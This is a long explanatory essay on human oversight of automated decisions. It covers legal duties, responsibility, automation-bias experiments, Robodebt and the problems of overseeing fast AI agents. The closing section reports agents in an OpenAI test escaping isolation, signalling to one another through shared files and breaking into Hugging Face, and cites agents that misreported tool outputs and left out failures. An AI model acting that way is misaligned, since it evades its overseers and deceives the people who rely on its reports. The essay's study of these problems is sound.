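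Some people believe that only a human can decide what is fair in an exceptional case. They may mean that humans reach better verdicts, though future software might reach better ones. But if they mean that a human is entitled to make such decisions and a machine is not, the software's accuracy doesn't determine whether it should make them.

### Reasons and a hearing

Someone facing a long prison sentence, a refusal of parole or dismissal from work needs to know the reasons to decide whether to accept the decision and how to contest it. Software can increasingly supply explanations, and a language model might write a clearer refusal letter than a hurried loan officer. But a clear letter may not give the real reasons for the refusal. An officer who doesn't understand the score may not give them either, and may invent a plausible explanation instead.

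A hearing also requires somebody to listen. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) imagine a teacher who talks to a student with consistently poor marks and learns that the student has an undiagnosed illness or is caring for siblings. The teacher can then extend deadlines or arrange support. A teacher can add this help even if marking software has graded every exam correctly.

According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, thinks people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can listen to those affected, who are entitled to an "ear".

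Some writers argue that an automated decision about something important is disrespectful in itself, because it reduces a person to their data. On this view, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the idea "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues are more receptive to a modest version, in which the human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the affected person's circumstances or giving them a chance to object.

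The modest version is more convincing, but if dignity depends on what the listener does, a machine that understood objections and could change the decision might respect it too. A defender of human hearings then has to explain why it matters that the listener is human. One answer is that a person, unlike a machine, can be ashamed of an unjust refusal and can be called to account for it by the applicant. Many people will reject this moral claim, but they can't refute it by showing that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

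Evidence about public attitudes gives the claim only limited support. A 2021 study cited by Crootof and colleagues found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or came from a third-party aggregator.

The case for a hearing applies only when the subject of a decision is a person, so it gives no reason to have a human decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile or repair a sewer. Even for loans, it supports giving each applicant access to an officer, which is much less work than having an officer check every output.

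### Is ethical judgement part of the legal duty?

The AI Act does not expressly require overseers to exercise ethical judgement. Oversight under the Act is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and commentators have inferred wider purposes. Crootof and colleagues, writing about a draft of the Act, concluded that its oversight requirement seemed meant both to correct errors and to protect dignity.

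Corrêa and colleagues say oversight may promote fairness by reducing bias, making someone accountable and bringing empathy into decisions. Reducing bias has the firmest basis in the EU AI Act, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. The Act doesn't define fairness as accountability or list empathy among the abilities overseers need. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. They also note that it doesn't state human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines connected the two.

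US Directive 3000.09 comes closer to an outright demand. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. That judgement will often be ethical, but it is also legal and tactical. The GDPR's right to human intervention doesn't expressly oblige the reviewer to depart from a policy whenever the result seems unjust. A bank that wants its officers to do so should include this in their instructions, since the law may not require it.

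### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They developed these conditions in the debate about autonomous weapons but intend them to apply more widely. They start from a theory that people are responsible for their actions only if they can respond to reasons and the process that leads to the action is their own. Under this theory, someone who was brainwashed into an action, for example, is not responsible for it.

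Under the first condition, tracking, what a system does has to depend on the moral reasons that people have in the situation at hand. This link must be reliable, so that the system would also have behaved correctly if the facts had been different. In one experiment, a program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A scoring model that treats every missed payment as a sign of unreliability has a similar fault, because it would misjudge a reliable applicant who missed a payment while in hospital.

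The relevant reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws even when its passenger wants to speed. Engineers can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings, such as by giving the car a separate lane if it can't deal safely with cyclists. Better software and well-chosen technical constraints can therefore do much to satisfy this condition.

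Tracing, the second condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does. They need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive.

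Tracing fails if the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with loans if the software company knows that its model can't determine why someone missed a payment, but the officers who sign the refusals believe that it can. Making the model more accurate would not meet the tracing condition, which concerns what people understand.

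Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet both, in which case the attack is under meaningful human control and the commander is plainly to blame.

A further difficulty is that the relevant reasons may not settle what to do, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A person choosing between careers in law and music may find neither better, yet not consider them exactly equal in value. In such a case, a system that tracked all the reasons still couldn't derive an answer from them. Its designers could give each reason a numerical weight, but only by assuming that the reasons can be measured on a common scale.

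Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research, but discusses two ways people make such choices. They can adopt a more precise version of the standard they are applying, or they can commit to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. A bank could do the first in advance by writing a tie-breaking rule for its software. More accurate predictions would not determine which rule to write, so people at the bank would still have to choose one and defend it.

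### Someone to answer for the result

Some medical software gives a doctor information and leaves the decision to the doctor. If the doctor really has that authority, it is reasonable to hold them responsible for the treatment. Corrêa and colleagues add that people can compensate victims and be deterred by liability, but an AI system cannot. Even very accurate software will sometimes harm someone, so a responsible party is still needed, though less often.

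This argument doesn't show that the responsible party must be the overseer. A company can pay compensation, and liability can deter it, even if none of its employees reviews individual decisions. Making the overseer responsible can also be unfair.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. In an earlier paper, Elish and Tim Hwang called such a person a "liability sponge".

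Crootof and colleagues cite the 2017 collision of the US destroyer *John McCain* with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed steering control to pass unnoticed between stations. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

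The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is less clear-cut. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls the driver a liability sponge, because people who passively watch a mostly reliable system predictably lose focus. The driver chose to watch the show and deserves some of the blame, but so does the company, which designed a job in which inattention was likely and could be fatal.

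In other cases the overseer may have done nothing wrong. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary recruiter who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert can't see its reasoning and has good grounds to trust it. It would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination, and he can't explain it. If he is named as the decision-maker, the applicant can complain about him, but he won't be able to answer the complaint.

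Fink sees the same problem in public administration, where civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. Leiden University reports that Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure. Fink also warns organisations against weakening other safeguards because a person is in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related criticism of UK and EU law, arguing that failures are often outside the human's control and that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement allows the person to do.

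### Matching blame to authority

A fair rule would limit the overseer's responsibility to what they could have done. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person might legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A loan officer who has all four and ignores an obvious mistake should answer for it. If the bank allows only ninety seconds per file, more of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set that limit.

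Operators also have some responsibility to find out whether they can do their job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check, or have others check, that the system will let the pilot do what they ought to. The designers must make such checks possible. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility passes back to the people who should have prevented it.

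Htin applies a well-known formula from US negligence law. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, asking a doctor to verify each result makes *B* practically infinite. Htin therefore proposes three duties that are easier to perform:

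- Deployers should design the work around what people can do, and train them for failures.
- Developers should show that they followed a recognised standard for managing risk, or courts should presume them negligent when unexplained harm occurs.
- Both should monitor the system in use and report failures.

Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Htin prefers negligence because strict liability might discourage innovation. *Humans Outside the Loop* also proposes moving liability from the person in the loop towards the people outside it whose choices shape the product.

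Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, extends the EU's strict liability for defective products to software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), it includes duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage, which the defendant can rebut. One covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured by diagnostic software may therefore be able to claim from its provider without proving that the doctor who used it was careless.

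This answers only part of the objection. The directive compensates victims, but it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the doctor or a prosecutor from charging a safety driver. It also covers product defects, so it offers little against a deployer that gives its overseers too little time to use a sound product. It doesn't help someone whose only loss is financial, such as an applicant wrongly refused a loan. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made evidence about AI easier to deal with in civil claims more generally, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has not proposed a successor.

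Contracts could fill part of the gap. Bauer argues that clients can't judge the quality of a provider's human backup, so the provider has to prove it by promising to pay if the backup fails. A promise to pay several times the client's loss would be more convincing than a promise of ordinary compensation. But English courts won't enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted preserving human capability as such an interest.

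## Does human oversight work when it is tested?

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Bainbridge, argues that a company may be giving people "an impossible task" if it installs a system because it outperforms people and then asks them to check it. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer can weigh more factors than the operator can, and faster. The operator therefore can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to assess the result.

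Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy out readings without taking them in.

Skills also fade without practice. An operator who normally only monitors has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the plant is hardest to control. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. By this reasoning, the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice.

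The loan officer from earlier sections can read an employer's letter that the scoring software never received, while Bainbridge's operator works largely from the same readings as the computer. Whether overseers help may therefore depend on whether they have information the system lacks, and overseers in some of the best-known experiments had no such information.

### Recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100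 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

The team then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 had advice from the fair AI, and 477 had advice from the generic AI. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

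The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team that ran the project, concluded that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment, compared the professionals' choices with the choices the AI recommended:

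| Average result | Professionals without AI | Professionals with generic AI | Professionals with fair AI | Generic AI's own picks | Fair AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and the advice did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by following it, although the fair hiring system would have helped little because the applicants it preferred got about 61 sums right, the average for all applicants.

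The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair AI. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices away from women and Italians. The conference paper describes the resulting bias against women as general, but in the full report it appears mainly among male participants. The fair AI did not remove German participants' preference for German applicants.

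Gaudeul and colleagues call the main pattern algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and contrast it with automation bias. However, participants who used the generic AI often went against its advice and still absorbed some of its prejudice. The warning about discrimination did not make them more careful, and they rated the two systems as equally fair. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it, so an organisation may learn little by asking overseers how much they rely on a system.

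The experiment is less informative about what a loan officer could add, because the professionals and the AI had the same facts about each applicant. Nobody could phone an applicant or read a hospital letter. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that professionals saw their value in this kind of case-by-case assessment. Adding up numbers for five minutes is also a weak substitute for doing a job, and the stakes were only a few euros. The results are strong evidence that a human decision-maker doesn't automatically filter out discrimination, but they leave open whether a well-informed one could.

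### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers have studied more closely what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each one, they saw a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

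When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs. Dratsch and colleagues also compared radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions but had no group that worked unaided, so their results can't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

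A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided readings and a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same cases with AI support, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

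Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% (about ten) to 39% (five or six). The eye-tracking data suggest a reason. Readers fixed their gaze on fewer points per second when the AI had flagged nothing.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly flagged healthy cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on the research, describes one such case in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI and only two did with it, even though the AI had marked three areas.

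Rejecting a system's mistaken warning seems easier than noticing something it left out. If this applies to lending, a loan officer who reviews refusals may catch some unjust ones, but an officer who glances through approvals is less likely to spot a fraud the software missed. However, the study had only ten readers, and the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases. The readers also always read without AI first, so the order may explain some of the change.

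How often people accept wrong advice varies considerably between experiments. In Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

#### Do explanations help?

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's errors when it explains itself. In the study, 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Each clinician made five choices unaided and 12 with a simulated AI recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time.

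The clinicians averaged 0.357 unaided. With a correct AI recommendation they averaged 0.384, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and with an incorrect one they fell to 0.299. These differences cancelled out, so their overall score with AI was 0.356. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone.

The lowest score, 0.262, was for wrong recommendations that came with a list of details from the patient's history that supposedly supported them. The score was 0.298 when wrong recommendations had no explanation. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so their experiment doesn't show that explanations make matters worse, but these explanations did fail to protect clinicians from bad advice.

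Clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning tended to be more confident in their choices and less accurate. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it followed its recommendations 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. This is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that a general course on AI will make an employee a good overseer.

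### When people do better with AI

All of these medical experiments used far more wrong advice than a good product should give. That is sensible for studying errors, but it means they can't show the overall effect in normal use. The MASAI trial in Sweden's breast screening programme comes much closer to showing that. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the trial involved 105,934 women. For about half of them, an AI system scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The other women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

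The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

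This is good evidence that people and AI can work well together when the AI directs human attention to the cases that need it. But MASAI compared two ways of organising human readers, and no group had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI.

A smaller experiment from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and distinguished the two groups more accurately with AI than without it, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported. The researchers found no clear change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time, so the benefit was modest.

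*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, by the breast radiologist Pesapane, contrasts the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues with a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in the share of cancers they detected. Pesapane thinks the difference lies in the person reading alongside the AI. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the eye-tracking researchers chose many cases because the AI had got them wrong. An AI that helps a radiologist on most days could still mislead them badly on a few.

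### Hundreds of experiments together

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task and on how good the AI is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone therefore pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

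People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If an organisation's system already outperforms its staff, the second comparison is the one that matters, because the organisation could let the system decide by itself.

The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

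Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The results suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who struggle to recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject. This is close to Bainbridge's argument, but with quantitative evidence.

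These experiments mostly tested older AI, and there was some hint of improvement in the later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of AI oversight, notes that the pooled loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The hint has not held up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters hadn't tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each step.

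An average of this kind counts a slightly worse essay the same as a slightly less accurate diagnosis, and gives no special weight to a rare disaster that a person prevents. The benchmark also assumes that an organisation knows in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better, which it often doesn't. Even so, a bank whose software is clearly more accurate than its officers should not expect them to raise average accuracy by making the final decision on every loan.

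#### Which designs do better?

In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that divide up the work may differ in other ways.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) offers more direct evidence on one feature, how well an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants received advice from several AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed on this feature, as measured by AUC, a statistic that is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The higher the AUC, the more often a participant with AI did better than either alone. A rise of 0.1 went with about two percentage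 points of extra accuracy beyond whichever of the two did better alone. That is a small gain, but it came from making the AI's errors easier to find, without making the AI more accurate.

### Poland and Australia

Experiments can't reproduce the pressures of a public office. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their personal data and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get, and people with the third profile were eligible for very little. The software was officially advisory, and staff could change the profile it assigned.

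Staff changed 0.58% of the software's classifications, or about one in 170, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon reported that staff lacked time to consider the result, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the software was objective, so the low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that the software was nearly always right. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

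Australian authorities removed human checks that had worked reasonably well. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, where it lacked better information, spread that income evenly over 26 fortnights, even though entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

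Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would treat the student as having A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, and would calculate a debt. Officers had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by obtaining payslips from employers. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to prove that the debt was wrong.

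Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging income to calculate debts was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against individual debts. The government did not appeal against those rulings or stop the scheme.

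### Why overseers fail

These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. The mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had long experience and the authority to disagree with the AI, but they failed because they looked less closely. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, which addresses attention and takes little effort.

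Polish job centre staff also had the formal power to disagree but too little time to use it. Extra information can add to the workload. AuntMinnie reports that in the mammography experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no AI prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Bainbridge cites an older study in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

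Human oversight of Robodebt failed mainly because the lawyers and tribunal members who could see the fault had no authority to stop the scheme. Better training or a clearer screen would have made no difference.

Incentives can make oversight fail even when the overseer has the time, knowledge and formal power to intervene, as with the Polish staff who feared their supervisors. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Incentives can also lead people to intervene too much. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present, apparently because they valued using their skills.

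### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

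Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's output is, and their interventions often make decisions less accurate or less fair. The objection applies even to policies that require meaningful involvement, because training, explanations and a formal right to override don't reliably produce it.

He also argues that the policies do harm. Lawmakers who believe that an official will catch the mistakes may permit an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable or unjust. The policies give false assurance and make a flawed system look legitimate. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who becomes the liability sponge described in the previous section.

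Green wants to replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all. If it proposed to rely on human oversight, it would also have to provide evidence that people can do this effectively. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

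Under such a rule, the Polish government would have had to show in advance that job centre staff could recognise and correct a wrong profile in the time available. A pilot would probably have revealed how rarely staff changed a profile. The Australian government would have had to publicly defend income averaging and its legal basis.

#### Conditions instead of removal

One reply to Green is that the evidence doesn't support a general verdict on human oversight, because the results vary so much with its design. Adding a human to equally accurate AIs lowered accuracy in judging hotel reviews and raised it in identifying birds. Swedish radiologists did well with an AI that sorted their work, while British readers did badly on cancers that an AI had failed to flag. A policy based only on the average would remove oversight where it works.

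Others reply that poor performance is a reason to set conditions for oversight. Sterz and colleagues require overseers to have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, which can be read as a list of what the Polish staff lacked. Laux accepts that overseers may fail and proposes testing them, rotating them and letting people challenge their decisions. On this view, a job centre that gives its staff thirty seconds per person should give them more time, because removing them would leave unemployed people with only the software.

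This is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish human review, but Green doesn't propose that. The disagreement is largely about who has to prove what, and when. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires the provider to design for oversight before the system goes on the market, and the deployer to assign capable people once it uses the system. Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would also require it to produce evidence that its overseers were effective and to give the public a chance to review that evidence.

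The experiments strongly support Green's claim that lawmakers can't assume overseers will correct errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study did not stop discrimination, and the clinicians who chose antidepressants did far worse than the simulated AI they were free to follow. Some popular remedies also did poorly. The clinicians did badly even when they were given explanations, long experience only partly protected the radiologists, and a warning about discrimination had no visible effect on recruiters and bankers. Anyone who defends oversight on condition that people receive "training" or "transparency" should have to say which kind and show that it works.

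There is much less evidence for the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. None of these experiments tested whether such a rule makes a government more willing to adopt an algorithm. The Polish case fits the claim, since calling the software advisory made it easier to defend. Robodebt doesn't fit it well, because officials took people out of the process and didn't need a human reviewer to justify the scheme. An officer who asked for payslips would have prevented many of the false debts.

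Some data also support the view that oversight works under certain conditions, particularly data on dividing up the work and on making an AI's uncertainty visible. But most of this evidence concerns accuracy, and overseers are also supposed to protect fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that the correct outcome is often unclear when such rights are at stake. For example, it is uncertain whether an employer's overseer has to accept the software provider's idea of a fair hiring decision. The evidence on accuracy also doesn't bear on other reasons for oversight, such as giving an applicant a hearing.

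Institutional oversight has been tested even less than individual oversight. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre calls for a broadly similar shift, with clear guidance on when to override an AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes and feedback to decision-makers about their own biases. These suggestions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them because they came from interviews and workshops held afterwards. Australia introduced Robodebt even though it already had lawyers, a tribunal and a parliament. An institution that reviews algorithms needs the power to stop them, just as a loan officer needs to be able to override an AI's recommendation.

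## Can oversight work when AI agents act faster than people can review?

In most of the experiments above, a person judged one recommendation at a time, but a person overseeing an AI agent faces a stream of small actions. Suppose the bank hands its loan applications to an agent that collects documents, queries a credit agency, emails employers, drafts decisions and updates customer files. Each step involves a tool call, which is a request to read or change something through other software. If an application takes 20 calls and the bank handles 100 applications a day, the agent makes 2,000 calls a day.

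A loan officer who spent 30 seconds on each of the agent's 2,000 calls would need nearly 17 hours to review one day's work. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the officer could give each call about 14 seconds. That might be long enough to see which file the agent opened, but not to find out why an applicant missed four payments.

Extra reviewers would be of limited help, because some harm becomes visible only when several steps are viewed together. The agent might read a hospital letter that an applicant sent to explain the arrears, add a summary to the customer's file, and then email the file to an insurance broker for a quote on cover for the loan. The bank may allow each step, but together they disclose the applicant's medical history to an insurer. Kaptein and colleagues propose software that tracks earlier steps, but it can block such a sequence only if somebody has anticipated it.

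Something similar happened at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another wrote files to an internal service for storing software components. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the agents used these files as a message board. They also reached the internet through the same service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reviewer who saw only one of those files might have found nothing odd about it.

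Agents also take reversible and irreversible steps at the same speed. The officer can overturn a mistaken refusal the next morning, but can't undo the disclosure of the hospital letter to the broker.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who oversee agents may get worse at it the longer they use them. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The same person often has to both use the agent and oversee it, and must keep approving steps for the work to continue. After a while they stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills needed to notice mistakes. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so careless approvals could also teach later agents that poor work is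 acceptable.

Bainbridge made the point about lost skills. Agents add a difficulty that her plant operators did not face, because an agent also describes its own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Other studies they cite found agents that misrepresented a tool's output or left failures out of their reports.

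The evidence for this argument is uneven. Much of it comes from chatbots, older forms of automation and programmers' accounts of their own habits, and nobody has yet measured whether deployed agents affect training. Someone who reviews an agent's code every day also gets practice at reviewing, which might offset some of the loss.

Practice does not seem to make reviewers stricter, however. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews that 400 people gave to code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews per person. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could better code, or reviewers having learned which tasks to give an agent.

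Users' accounts suggest that fatigue is a likely part of the explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful as they used agents more. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and some skipped review when in a hurry. An agent that treated their repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust would therefore be mistaken.

Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed choice. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever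 code the script contains. Because the study only examined reports of problems, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.
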